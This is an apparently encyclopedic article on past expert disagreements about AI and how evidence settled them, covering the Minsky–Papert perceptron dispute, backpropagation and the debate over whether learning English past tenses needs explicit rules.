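# Past expert disagreements about AI that later evidence settled

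## What it means for a disagreement about AI to be settled

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do tasks that normally take human intelligence, such as translating a letter or recognising a face. The mathematician John McCarthy coined the term in his proposal for a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. Researchers have disagreed ever since about what such machines could do, how to build them and how soon they would come. Many of these disagreements faded. Others were settled because the two sides had committed to different expectations beforehand, and an experiment or the passing of a deadline then showed that one side was wrong.

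### Rules, networks and training

One of the oldest disagreements in AI is over where a machine's knowledge should come from. In symbolic AI, people write the knowledge down as explicit symbols and rules, and the program applies the rules by logic. Douglas Lenat began the most famous attempt, Cyc, in 1984, hoping to give a machine common sense. By 2017, his team had entered 1.5 million terms and 24.5 million rules, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

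A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and nobody writes its rules. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how much one unit's output counts with the next. An early network, the perceptron of the Cornell psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, fed signals from 400 light sensors to about 1,000 units and produced a single output. Modern networks stack their units in layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) explains that in a network for images, the first layers may come to detect edges, and deeper ones combine the edges into faces or objects. Connectionism is the view that neural networks are a good model of thought, or a good way to build AI. Connectionists and symbolists competed for the same money for decades.

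Training sets the values of a network's weights. The network produces an answer for an example, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This repeats over as many as billions of examples. Because nobody specifies which features of an example matter, it can be hard to find out afterwards which ones the network relies on, and this has undermined more than one test that seemed sound.

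Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model (the finished program), usually counted in arithmetic operations. Scaling means improving a model by increasing its size, training data and compute. Bengio and colleagues report that for about a decade most progress came from larger training runs, but that by 2025 more of it came from refining models after the main training run and letting them calculate for longer before answering.

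A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, describe the usual procedure, in which the network guesses a hidden part of a sentence and repeats this over large parts of the web and whole collections of books. The trained network can answer questions and carry out tasks that nobody specifically trained it for. Researchers compare these models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. Both sides of a disagreement can look at the same benchmark score, but the score can overstate a model's ability, most obviously when the test questions were already in its training data.

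### The test

A dispute counts as settled when the sides predicted different observations beforehand, and the losing side or neutral judges accepted the result.

The timing matters because people revise their memories so that they seem to have been right all along. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) note this problem in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* and therefore judge forecasters only by what they wrote at the time, ignoring later clarifications.

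Armstrong and colleagues say a prediction must constrain expectations, meaning that someone who believes it must expect to see something that a disbeliever does not. Many confident arguments about AI fail this test. In 1961 J. R. Lucas argued that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, a mathematical statement that in effect asserts its own unprovability. His argument puts no limit on anything a machine might do. Armstrong and colleagues extract a weaker claim from the intuition behind it, that self-reference will cause trouble for advanced AI systems. An experimenter could check this claim, but Lucas might not have recognised it as his. Whoever extracts a testable claim can also cheat by overstating an opponent's claim or making an ally's more modest.

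A disagreement's losing side should accept the result before it counts as settled, because they have the strongest motive to find a flaw in the experiment. If they look for one and give up, the result is probably sound. Their acceptance doesn't determine whether the claim is true, and it is a fallible sign, since people also concede because they are tired or because the funding has moved. Some people never concede anything, so the verdict of neutral judges is enough instead.

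Evidence often decides only part of a dispute, so it helps to distinguish disputes that are settled, settled in part, and overtaken. A dispute is settled when evidence decides all of it. For example, two engineers disagree over whether a chess program will beat the town champion before Christmas, and it wins in November. A dispute is settled in part when evidence decides one of the claims at issue and leaves another open. Suppose a critic holds that a program will never write a good sonnet because it has no feelings. If it writes one that the critic admires, the prediction was wrong, but whether the program has feelings remains open. A dispute is overtaken when the field adopts a method that the old objection does not apply to, even though nobody has refuted the objection. For example, specialists might argue for years over whether a speech recogniser that uses a pronouncing dictionary can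 cope with regional accents, until everyone switches to a recogniser without one.

An overtaken dispute looks much like a settled one because the arguing stops in both. In *Relative Frequency Controversies and the Growth of Biological Knowledge*, Kovaka and Novick (2024) studied arguments in biology about how often each of several known processes produces some effect. They found that scientists typically abandon these arguments because they lose interest, often after decades. One such argument was about whether new species can form without geographical separation. In 1963 the leading view was that new animal species almost never form this way. Theorists then showed that it was possible, and biologists found actual cases using genetic methods. The argument shifted to how common these cases were, and some biologists now want to stop classifying the formation of species by geography. Biologists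 learned a great deal about the conditions that favour each process, but they never answered the original question.

Allen Newell, a founder of symbolic AI, recorded few clear settlements among the field's early disputes. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, listed about thirty disputes from AI's first quarter-century, with rough start and end dates, and found some fifteen active at any one time. He labelled only one "settled": whether a mechanism can have a purpose, which he regarded as closed in the 1940s, before AI had a name. For most of the others, he recorded which discipline had split from which. Several disputes returned after an apparent end, and the choice between serial and parallel processing appears three times. "Symbolic versus continuous systems", a forerunner of the dispute between rules and networks, has a start date of 1955 and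 no end date. Newell admitted that he was a partisan in some of these disputes and urged readers to treat his list with great caution. His partisanship gave him reason to claim victories, however, and he reported hardly any.

### Why so many disputes never qualify

Vague words are the most common obstacle to settling a disagreement. Mitchell and Krakauer point out that "understanding", in its humanlike sense, has no rigorous definition. They cite a 2022 survey that asked 480 language researchers whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and compute, understand language "in some nontrivial sense". The researchers split 51% to 49%, but because the wording was vague, two who expected exactly the same behaviour from future models could have given opposite answers.

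A vague word such as "understanding" also lets both sides cite the same result as support. In one benchmark, a model reads a short argument and picks which of two statements fits it. For instance, an argument for letting felons vote comes with the statements that grand theft auto is a felony and that it is not. BERT, an early language model, scored close to human level, and an admirer could reasonably have called that understanding. Then a research group noticed that the presence of words such as "not" helped to predict the right answer. When the group removed these cues from the test, BERT's score fell to roughly that of random guessing.

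The altered test settled only where BERT's score had come from. The larger argument about understanding continued. Mitchell and Krakauer suspect that for much bigger models, any such test may contain statistical patterns that permit a near-perfect score without humanlike understanding. If they are right, no benchmark result could establish that a model has such understanding. They ask for new benchmarks and for methods that probe the mechanisms inside a model, but the argument can't be settled until the two sides agree on what such a probe would have to find.

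"Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) has the same problem. Bengio and colleagues define it as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on "all or almost all cognitive tasks", which leaves open how many tasks may be missing. According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), the term once belonged to technical papers and its meaning has since shifted. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, speaking for himself, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold. The Australian specialists consulted for Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) disagreed with OpenAI's claim.

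Benchmark scores did little to settle disagreements. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system must work out the goals of unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Both figures are sound, so sceptics and enthusiasts can each cite the one that supports their view.

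A prediction also needs a date, because without one its defender can always say the event is still to come. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute searched the online literature and collected 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012. Armstrong and colleagues report that only 95 of them gave a timeline for AI's development. Even a dated prediction can be too vague to check easily. One author in their survey expected an "Omega point" in 2040, but a reader has to study the paper closely to learn what would count as one. Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation, which is vague about both the event and the deadline.

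People also change their claims during a disagreement. In Newell's account, sceptics denied in the 1940s that machines could have purpose, and in the 1950s that they could have intelligence. In the 1960s, when programs had begun to solve problems, some said that they could never really learn. Each of these claims is fair to test, but someone who moves from one to the next without conceding anything holds a position that no machine could refute.

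*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, traces the opposing positions mainly to different forecasts and different beliefs about what causes what, and much less to different values. It also cites a separate project in which opposing experts worked together for months and reached the same conclusion. This gives some hope of settling disagreements about AI, because evidence can bear on a forecast in a way that it cannot bear on a value. The hard part is getting two people to state the specific forecast they disagree about before the argument turns into one about which camp they belong to.

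### Four kinds of claim

Even a well-worded dispute tends to combine several claims. Armstrong and colleagues sort predictions about AI into dated milestones, conditional scenarios, plans, and general statements about the field, including claims that something is impossible. A different division is more useful for judging how a dispute ended. It separates claims that something is impossible, that one method will outperform another, that something will happen by a certain date, and that a laboratory result will change practice.

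In a hypothetical example set in 1990, four experts discuss machine translation of court judgments. The first says that no program will ever translate them to a professional standard. The second says that a program that learns from old translations will do better than one built on rules of grammar. The third expects a program to pass the court translators' examination by 2005, and the fourth adds that the courts will stop hiring translators once this happens. In 2003, a program that learns from old translations passes the examination.

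The claim that AI could not meet a professional standard has been refuted, provided that everyone had accepted the examination as the measure of that standard. A single success refutes a claim of impossibility, but no number of failures can establish one. That requires a mathematical proof, which covers only the machines it describes.

The third expert was right, but would have been wrong if the same program had passed in 2006. Predictions with a deadline are the easiest to judge because they can be checked once the deadline passes, but a missed deadline is only weak evidence about whether the predicted achievement is possible.

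Whether learning beats rules is still open, because the learning systems may have had ten times the compute, or nobody may have been paid to write a serious set of rules. A fair comparison of methods requires the same benchmark and comparable resources, and even then the result holds only for the data and machines of the time.

The examination provides almost no evidence about hiring, because courts care about cost, liability and rare disastrous mistakes, and an examination measures none of these well. Bengio and colleagues call this general problem an "evaluation gap", meaning that systems often do better in controlled tests than in real use. In their assessment, which covers evidence published before December 2025, AI systems could beat physicians' diagnostic accuracy in some simulated settings but still lacked the consistency that clinics need. Finding out whether practice has changed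 requires observing it directly.

Experts often move from one of these claims to another, usually by inferring from an impressive test result that somebody's job will change. The prediction that AI would replace radiologists within five years combined a claim about practice with a deadline.

### The choice of cases

The nine disputes that follow range from the 1960s argument over neural networks to forecasts of when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. To be included, each needed public statements that named experts made before the evidence came in, a later test that bore on those statements, and a record of how the people involved reacted. That record shows who updated, meaning who changed their estimate of a claim's probability in response to the evidence. Several of the disputes were only partly settled or were overtaken by later events.

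Records that full survive mainly for famous disagreements, which are not a random sample. Wang and Potter included any predictions they could find, even obscure ones. The nine cases are closer to the other half of Armstrong and colleagues' work, a close reading of five well-known predictions. That method can show how an argument went wrong, but not how often similar arguments do. People are also more likely to retell a disagreement if the favoured side lost, so counting which side won does not give a reliable success rate.

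## Whether neural networks with several layers could be trained

Frank Rosenblatt, who built the perceptron, and Marvin Minsky had been classmates at the Bronx High School of Science. In the late 1950s and early 1960s they quarrelled publicly about neural networks at conferences. Minsky then spent several years with the mathematician Seymour Papert on a book about what perceptrons could and could not do. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) reconstructs the dispute from documents and from interviews with Minsky, Papert and many of the researchers they had criticised.

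Both sides of the dispute over *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book, knew that a neural network with one layer of adjustable weights had severe limits. They disagreed about whether anyone would find a good way to train a network with more than one. Popular accounts overstate the dispute by saying the book proved that neural networks could not work.

### What a single layer can compute

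Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, define a perceptron as a device that decides by adding up evidence. An image X falls on a grid of sensors, the retina. Simple tests, φ₁ to φₙ, each examine part of the image and give 1 or 0. Each test has a weight α, and the perceptron's answer ψ is

ψ(X) = 1 if α₁φ₁(X) + α₂φ₂(X) + … + αₙφₙ(X) > θ, and 0 otherwise,

where θ is a threshold. In Rosenblatt's machine no test looked at more than 40 of the 400 sensors. Training changes the weights and the threshold but leaves the tests alone. When the perceptron wrongly answers 0, the procedure raises the weights of the tests that gave 1, and when it wrongly answers 1, the procedure lowers them. Rosenblatt claimed that this would find a correct set of weights after a finite number of corrections, provided that one existed. Minsky later said that he hadn't believed this at first, and that it turned out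 to be mathematically correct. He then began to worry about tasks for which no correct weights exist.

Exclusive-or is the smallest such task. The output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Take a single unit with weights w₁ and w₂ that gives 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ. The four possible inputs impose four conditions:

- Inputs 0, 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ θ.
- Inputs 1, 0 must give 1, so w₁ > θ.
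- Inputs 0, 1 must give 1, so w₂ > θ.
- Inputs 1, 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the fourth condition. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so no training procedure can find them.

One extra unit between the inputs and the output, called a hidden unit, removes the difficulty. The hidden unit can have a weight of 1 from each input and a threshold of 1.5, so that it comes on only when both inputs are on. The output unit then has a weight of 1 from each input, a weight of −2 from the hidden unit and a threshold of 0.5.

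| Inputs | Hidden unit | Sum reaching the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

All of this was already known in 1969. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks, and added that networks with intermediate layers could compute any logical function. But Hawkins wrote that nobody had a general rule for training the intermediate layers.

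### What *Perceptrons* proved and what it guessed

A perceptron can compute anything if one of its tests can use the whole image, because that test could compute the answer by itself. Minsky and Papert therefore restricted the tests to get a useful theory. They defined a perceptron's order as the largest number of image points that any of its tests uses, and asked what order each task requires.

Recognizing convex figures requires tests on only three points at a time, because a figure fails to be convex if two of its points have a point between them that lies outside the figure. Parity, or whether the number of active points is odd or even, is the worst case, since it requires at least one test that examines every point on the retina. Connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece, requires tests that examine more points as the retina grows. On a grid of 100 by 100 points, the tests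 must each examine many hundreds of points.

Their simplest proof about connectedness limits each test to a small circle, rather than limiting how many points it can use. It uses four long figures that differ only at their two ends, which are too far apart for any one test to cover both. The first figure is disconnected. Altering either end makes it connected, but altering both makes it disconnected again. A correct perceptron must score the first figure at or below the threshold, and either alteration must raise the score above it. Since no test covers both ends, making both alterations adds both increases, so the score is higher still and the perceptron wrongly classifies the fourth figure as connected. The algebra is the same as for exclusive-or, with the figure's two ends as the inputs.

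These theorems hold however long anyone trains the machine, but they apply only when the tests are fixed and limited. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) credited Minsky and Papert with pointing out that a large enough layer of hidden units can support any mapping from inputs to outputs. So Minsky and Papert conceded in their book that suitable multilayer networks exist.

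Minsky and Papert had no theorem about whether networks with several layers could be trained. They saw no reason to expect the perceptron's virtues to carry over to a version with many layers, and they called it an important research problem to confirm or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They allowed that someone might discover a powerful convergence theorem. They were open that their view was a guess, though "sterile" is vague and they gave no way to measure it.

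### Why the argument stopped around 1970

Rosenblatt had acknowledged the problem in his 1962 book. It listed fifteen unsolved difficulties, including how to adjust the earlier connections in a network and how to separate a figure from its background, a problem close to connectedness. He also described a "back-propagating error correction procedure" that passed corrections from the output back towards the sensors, but he had no quantitative theory of how it would perform.

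Two other groups worked on the same problem. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford got a network with three units in its first layer and one in its second to learn a variety of responses, by changing as few units as possible after each error. They tried repeatedly to find a general rule for larger networks but never succeeded, and Widrow told Olazaran that this was why he left the field. Charles Rosen's group at the Stanford Research Institute failed too. Their units all switched abruptly between 0 and 1 at a threshold. A small change to a hidden unit's weights usually left the output unchanged, so the researchers had no slope to follow and could not tell which hidden weight had caused an error.

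By 1966 both groups had turned to other work. Widrow applied his learning rule for single layers to antennas and telephone equipment, where it worked very well. Rosen's group hired one of Minsky's students to teach them the programming language of symbolic AI and built a mobile robot called Shakey. Only Rosenblatt's group was left to answer Minsky and Papert's book. David Block, Rosenblatt's colleague at Cornell, replied in 1970 that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots either. He added that perceptron researchers had regarded the single layer as a temporary handhold, while Minsky and Papert treated it as the final structure.

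Money was short by then. Marvin Denicoff, who handled grants at the Office of Naval Research, recalled awards of forty or fifty thousand dollars, while ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, could spend millions. A Cornell colleague blamed the collapse of Rosenblatt's funding on the Mansfield Amendment, which tied defence research to military needs. The amendment can be only part of the explanation, since it applied to the 1970 budget and Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before the book appeared. Rosenblatt spent his last years on a perceptron meant to see, hear and speak, and died in a boating accident in 1971.

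Olazaran argues that no evidence compelled anyone to abandon neural networks, and that the controversy closed because symbolic AI had the funders, the computers and the institutions. This is half convincing, because he assumes from the start that technical superiority is the outcome of a controversy and so can't explain how it ended. That assumption leaves him little room to reach a different conclusion. His own interviews show that the people who most wanted multilayer training to work gave up largely because they couldn't do it. He is more convincing on why the failure to train two layers was taken to mean that the whole approach was finished. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon cited the absence of specific competing hypotheses as evidence for symbolic AI, but there were none partly because hardly anyone was funding a competitor.

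### How backpropagation works

The solution was to replace the abrupt threshold with a smooth curve. In the procedure that Rumelhart and colleagues published in 1986, each unit j adds up its weighted inputs and a bias (an adjustable constant that does the work of a threshold) to get a total netⱼ. Its output is oⱼ = 1/(1 + e^(−netⱼ)), which rises gradually from 0 to 1. A small change in any weight now makes a small, calculable change in the error. Training starts from small random weights, because hidden units that began with equal weights could never become different from one another. It then repeats these steps:

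1. Present an example and calculate the outputs layer by layer up to the final one.
2. Measure the error as half the sum of (tⱼ − oⱼ)² over the output units, where tⱼ is the correct value.
3. Give each output unit an error signal δⱼ = (tⱼ − oⱼ)oⱼ(1 − oⱼ). The last two factors are the slope of the curve.
4. Pass the signals backwards. A hidden unit's error signal is oⱼ(1 − oⱼ) multiplied by the sum of δₖwₖⱼ over the units k that it feeds, where wₖⱼ is the weight of the connection from j to k.
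5. Change the weight from each unit i to unit j by ηδⱼoᵢ, where η is a small number called the learning rate.

Suppose an output unit gives 0.8 when the answer should be 0. Its error signal is −0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.128. A hidden unit with an output of 0.5 connects to the output unit through a weight of 2, so the hidden unit's signal is 0.25 × 2 × −0.128 = −0.064. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weight from an input of 1 to that hidden unit falls by 0.032. The rule thus calculates how much each hidden weight contributed to the mistake, which Widrow had been unable to work out. The backward pass takes about as much calculation as the forward one.

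Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks with hidden units on the problems that had made single layers look hopeless. One network learned exclusive-or after 558 passes through the four examples. Another, with four inputs and four hidden units, learned parity after 2,825 presentations of each of the sixteen possible patterns. Its hidden units counted the inputs that were off. A third learned to tell whether a string of six digits was symmetrical using only two hidden units, a neater solution than its designers had thought of.

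Paul Werbos, a Harvard doctoral student, had already worked out an equivalent method by the early 1970s, and took it to Minsky in 1970 or 1971. By Werbos's account, he presented it as a way round the conclusions of *Perceptrons*, and Minsky wasn't interested. Werbos had an interest in telling it this way, but Minsky brought him up unprompted in an interview with Olazaran. Minsky called the idea trivial and said he hadn't considered it practical, partly because such methods usually got stuck. So within about two years of publishing his guess, Minsky was offered a way to test it and rejected it for a reason he and Papert would give again in 1988. Werbos's committee did not think neural networks were enough for a thesis, and he applied the method to a forecasting problem in political science instead.

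### Whether training would get stuck or fail on large problems

Backpropagation is a form of gradient descent. If the error is pictured as the height of a landscape, with one direction for each weight, the method always steps downhill. When a network has linear outputs and no hidden units, the landscape is shaped like a bowl, so going downhill leads to the bottom. With hidden units there may be local minima, which are hollows where every small step leads up even though there is much lower ground elsewhere.

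Minsky and Papert pressed this point in a new chapter for the 1988 edition of their book, which Olazaran quotes at length. They wrote that backpropagation can fail to find a solution that exists, and in that narrow sense is weaker than Rosenblatt's procedure. They worried more about how it would perform on larger problems. Everyone in the early days of cybernetics, they wrote, had known that hill-climbing (the same method, but maximizing instead of minimizing) worked on easy problems and nearly always became impractical on bigger ones. The parity network had needed 45,200 presentations to master four inputs, and they asked whether anyone could say if that was good or bad. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, warned that the revival might be built "on quicksand", since it rested on toy problems and had no theory to show performance would hold up at realistic scale.

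The 1986 experiments gave evidence about local minima but not about scale. In hundreds of runs on exclusive-or, Rumelhart and colleagues saw the network get stuck twice. Both times it answered two patterns correctly and gave a useless 0.5 for the other two, and more training did not help. They also found that a minimal network reliably got stuck when learning to add two-digit binary numbers. Yves Chauvin, a student in their laboratory, varied the number of hidden units in the exclusive-or network and found that larger networks were easier to train. Training took about 245 presentations with two hidden units and about 120 with thirty-two.

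A short mathematical argument helps to explain why. Suppose each training example gives the output unit a pattern of incoming signals, and no pattern is a weighted sum of the others. This requires at least as many signals, counting the bias, as examples. At the bottom of a hollow the gradient is zero, so the patterns, each multiplied by its error signal, add up to zero. Because no pattern is a weighted sum of the others, every error signal must be zero, and the network has every example right. In the version of the exclusive-or network that got stuck, the output unit received three signals for four examples. It received four in the version with direct connections from the inputs, and none of those runs got stuck. Mathematicians later proved related results for deep networks with very wide layers. These results don't show that a network will do well on examples outside its training set.

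Other theoretical results supported the critics. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that deciding whether suitable weights exist is NP-complete even for a network of three threshold units, which puts it among problems widely believed to have no fast general method. The powerful convergence theorem that Minsky and Papert had mentioned was therefore unlikely to cover every case. Parity is also still hard to learn by gradient descent. Suppose the answer is the parity of some unknown subset of n inputs. There are 2ⁿ possible subsets, and their parities are uncorrelated with one another. As a result, the part of the gradient that depends on the right subset has an average squared size on the order of 1/2ⁿ. With thirty inputs that is about a billionth, which is too small to guide training.

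Researchers had to find out by experiment whether ordinary problems were more like parity or more like exclusive-or. Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English. It read seven letters at a time through 203 input units and used 80 hidden units to choose the sound of the middle letter. After training on 1,024 words from one speaker, it was 95% accurate on those words and 78% accurate on a new passage from the same speaker. DECtalk, a commercial program built from hand-written rules, performed better, but it had taken years to develop, while NETtalk had taken a summer. In 1989 a backgammon network trained by backpropagation beat all seven other programs at a computer games tournament in London.

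These networks were still small, so in 1989 it was reasonable to fear that gradient descent would generally break down on large problems. Later evidence showed that this fear was wrong. A deep network trained the same way won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, and language models with billions of weights now depend on backpropagation.

### How the history changed

The field grew very quickly once the method was published. By one estimate in Olazaran, the number of neural network researchers rose from 200 to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. At a 1986 conference in Snowbird, Utah, a speaker mentioned that Widrow had done something similar in 1963. Widrow was in the audience and had to raise his hand and introduce himself because nobody there knew him.

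Accounts of the 1969 book's effect also changed. In 1981, when neural networks were still out of favour, Minsky told the writer Jeremy Bernstein that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons and "our book put a stop to those". He regretted that the book had been too thorough and left students nothing to do. By 1988 Papert was retelling the affair as a version of Snow White, with himself and Minsky as the huntsmen sent to kill her. He admitted that some hostility lay behind the research and that they were driven partly by seeing money go to misleading applications. He was also somewhat annoyed at how the new neural network movement had developed. But he said that they had been trying to understand perceptrons, that more than half of their book reported things perceptrons could do, and that people in a research culture looking for one universal mechanism had taken it as proof that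 networks were universally bad. He thought their successors were still judging networks as good or bad overall instead of asking, as he and Minsky had, what they are good for.

*A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) argues that the official reading of the debate, in which neural networks had to be abandoned, grew out of symbolic AI's need for legitimacy, and that people rewrote it after neural network research revived. Papert is right about the text of *Perceptrons*, whose theorems cover much less than the book's reputation suggests. Still, Minsky's remarks in 1981 suggest that he was comfortable with the broader reading while it prevailed.

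Neither Minsky nor Papert fully conceded. Minsky told Olazaran that "efficient" had meant a few thousand trials in the 1960s, that a million was no longer so bad, and that nobody knew whether the new networks could solve any difficult problem. His point about the number of trials is fair, but it also shows how vague the word "sterile" had been.

### Whether the critics were right for their time

The limits of single-layer perceptrons are settled and were never seriously disputed. The theorems about parity and connectedness were not refuted, but they stopped being an objection to neural networks in general once researchers gave up fixed tests and let the hidden layers learn their own. Minsky and Papert also guessed that training several layers would prove fruitless. That question is settled against them in the judgment of the rest of the field, though not in their own. Their demand for a theory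 of which tasks are easy or hard to learn has been met only in part.

Minsky and Papert's guess about multilayer networks can be defended more generously as right for the computers they had. Minsky told Olazaran that in 1970 computers were perhaps too slow and expensive for backpropagation. Papert, who wanted to show that the revival of neural networks owed nothing to new hardware, wrote that the recent demonstrations "could have been done in 1970 with ease". Rough arithmetic supports Papert's claim for the small problems. The parity experiment needs roughly ten million operations, which a machine doing 100,000 a second would finish in a couple of minutes. NETtalk had about 18,000 weights and needed some five billion operations, or about fifteen hours on the same machine. That run would have been expensive in 1970, but a well-equipped laboratory could have managed it, though it could not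 have trained networks on the scale of those of 2012.

Papert's point somewhat weakens his own side's case, because if the demonstrations would have cost little in 1970, so would a first test of the research problem that he and Minsky had called important. What was missing was a smooth activation function and someone willing to fund the attempt. The critics were right that the existing machines did not work and that building bigger ones of the same kind was a poor use of money, but they had much weaker grounds for expecting networks with several layers to fail.

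## Whether language and thought need explicit rules

The two-volume work in which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams presented backpropagation also had a chapter on English verbs by David Rumelhart and James McClelland. It described a neural network that turned verbs into their past tenses, such as *walk* into *walked* and *sing* into *sang*, without being given a rule for adding *-ed*. Linguists at the time generally agreed that people's knowledge of a language consists of rules, but if a network could form past tenses without them, perhaps people did too.

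In 1988 the journal *Cognition* published two long replies in the same volume. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince criticized the verb network in detail. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that networks could not explain why anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". Both replies combine a claim about what networks can do with a claim about what explains human language and thought. Later experiments provide much more evidence about the first claim than the second.

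### A network without a rule for *-ed*

Speakers pronounce *-ed* in one of three ways, depending on the verb's last sound (*sacked*, *sagged*, *patted*). Even children will supply *wugged* as the past tense of the invented verb *wug*, so speakers have not simply memorised the results. Children also tend to say *comed* after a period of correctly saying *came*. The obvious explanation is that they have discovered a rule and are applying it too widely.

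Rumelhart and McClelland offered a different explanation, a network that learned to form the past tense. The network had a fixed number of inputs, but words vary in length, so they represented each word as an unordered set of three-sound fragments. *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (Kirov and Cotterell, 2018) gives the example of *cat*, which becomes "start-c-a", "c-a-t" and "a-t-end". To save units, Rumelhart and McClelland broke the fragments down into phonetic features, such as whether a sound is a vowel. Each output unit was a perceptron that predicted one feature of the past tense and was trained with Rosenblatt's old correction procedure. The network therefore had a single layer of adjustable weights, the design whose limits Minsky and Papert had analyzed.

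The network's output was a set of features, which is hard to turn back into a word. So for each verb, Rumelhart and McClelland picked a few plausible candidates by hand, such as *break*, *broke*, *brake* and *braked*, and took the closest match as the network's answer. They trained it on 506 verbs. It learned many regular and irregular forms, inflected some verbs that were not in its training set, and went through a phase of errors like *bringed*. They concluded that a child learning the past tense need not figure out what the rules are, "nor even that there are rules".

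### Pinker and Prince's objections

Pinker and Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism*, called the network a tour de force because it made predictions precise enough for a critic to check. They checked them and estimated, according to Kirov and Cotterell, that the network preferred the correct past tense for only about 67% of English verb stems. It turned regular verbs into irregular ones, such as *ping* into *pang*, while children nearly always make the opposite error. It also produced blends such as *ated*. Children occasionally say *ated* too, but Pinker and Prince thought this was because the children had mistaken *ate* for a present tense.

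Several failures came from representing words as three-sound fragments. In Oykangand, an Australian language, *algal* means "straight" and *algalgal* means "ramrod straight". The two words contain the same fragments, so the network could not tell them apart. *Slit* and *silt* have no fragments in common, so the network could not represent their similarity. Yet it could easily learn to reverse every word, turning *brag* into *garb*, which no human language does. Even the network's childlike phase of errors was suspect, because Rumelhart and McClelland had trained it on irregular verbs first and then added a large number of regular ones, though surveys of speech to children had found that the proportion of regular verbs stays constant.

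Pinker and Prince proposed that people use two mechanisms. A rule adds *-ed* to any verb, whatever it sounds like, and memory stores the irregular forms. Because this memory works by association, people occasionally extend an irregular pattern to a similar-sounding verb. Pinker and Prince accepted networks as models of this memory, but they thought that for regular verbs a network was "the wrong tool for the job".

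Pinker and Prince were more careful about networks in general than their reputation suggests. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked them on an electronic mailing list whether they thought networks could never learn the past tense. *Pinker & Prince Reply (short version)* (1988) answered that "there may be some nets that can learn it", and that their argument was about how children learn it. But they predicted that the same failures would appear in other networks that link the sound features of a stem to those of its past tense. Dana Egedi and Richard Sproat had already built one with three layers, backpropagation and a different way of encoding sounds, and its successes and failures were virtually identical to those of the original network.

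Harnad conjectured that a better statistical learner would easily pick up the regular pattern from a representative sample of verbs. Pinker and Prince replied that a real demonstration of this would be "a significant advance" and warned him against treating networks as "miraculous wonder tissue".

### The 2018 retest

Kirov and Cotterell came close to that demonstration. They used an encoder-decoder, a design from machine translation. One network reads the verb one sound at a time, and another writes the past tense one sound at a time, looking back at the verb as it goes. They didn't give the model phonetic features, so it had to learn its own representation of each sound. Because it reads sounds in order, it can distinguish *algal* from *algalgal* while still representing what *slit* and *silt* share.

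They trained it on 80% of a list of 4,039 verbs, 168 of them irregular, and tested it on verbs they had held back. They compared it with a rule-learning program by the linguists Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes, which they considered the most direct working version of Pinker and Prince's proposal.

| Percentage correct | Rule learner | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular verbs seen in training | 0.0 | 97.6 |
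| New regular verbs | 100.0 | 98.9 |
| New irregular verbs | 0.0 | 28.6 |
| All new verbs | 94.5 | 95.1 |

The network's advantage is in the irregular verbs. On new verbs as a whole, the difference between the two programs was not statistically significant. The rule learner got every new regular verb right, though its designers had helped it by supplying phonetic features and a list of sound sequences that English forbids. The network got only 28.6% of new irregular verbs right, which is understandable because nobody could guess *went* from *go*. It did produce *slung* and *forsook* correctly without having been trained on either.

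The network produced no blends like *ated*. When it got an irregular verb wrong, it always treated the verb as regular, as in *throwed*, which people also tend to do with unfamiliar verbs. Kirov and Cotterell call its errors humanlike, but this slightly overstates the resemblance, since the network also produced *thun* for *thin* and *traud* for *try*.

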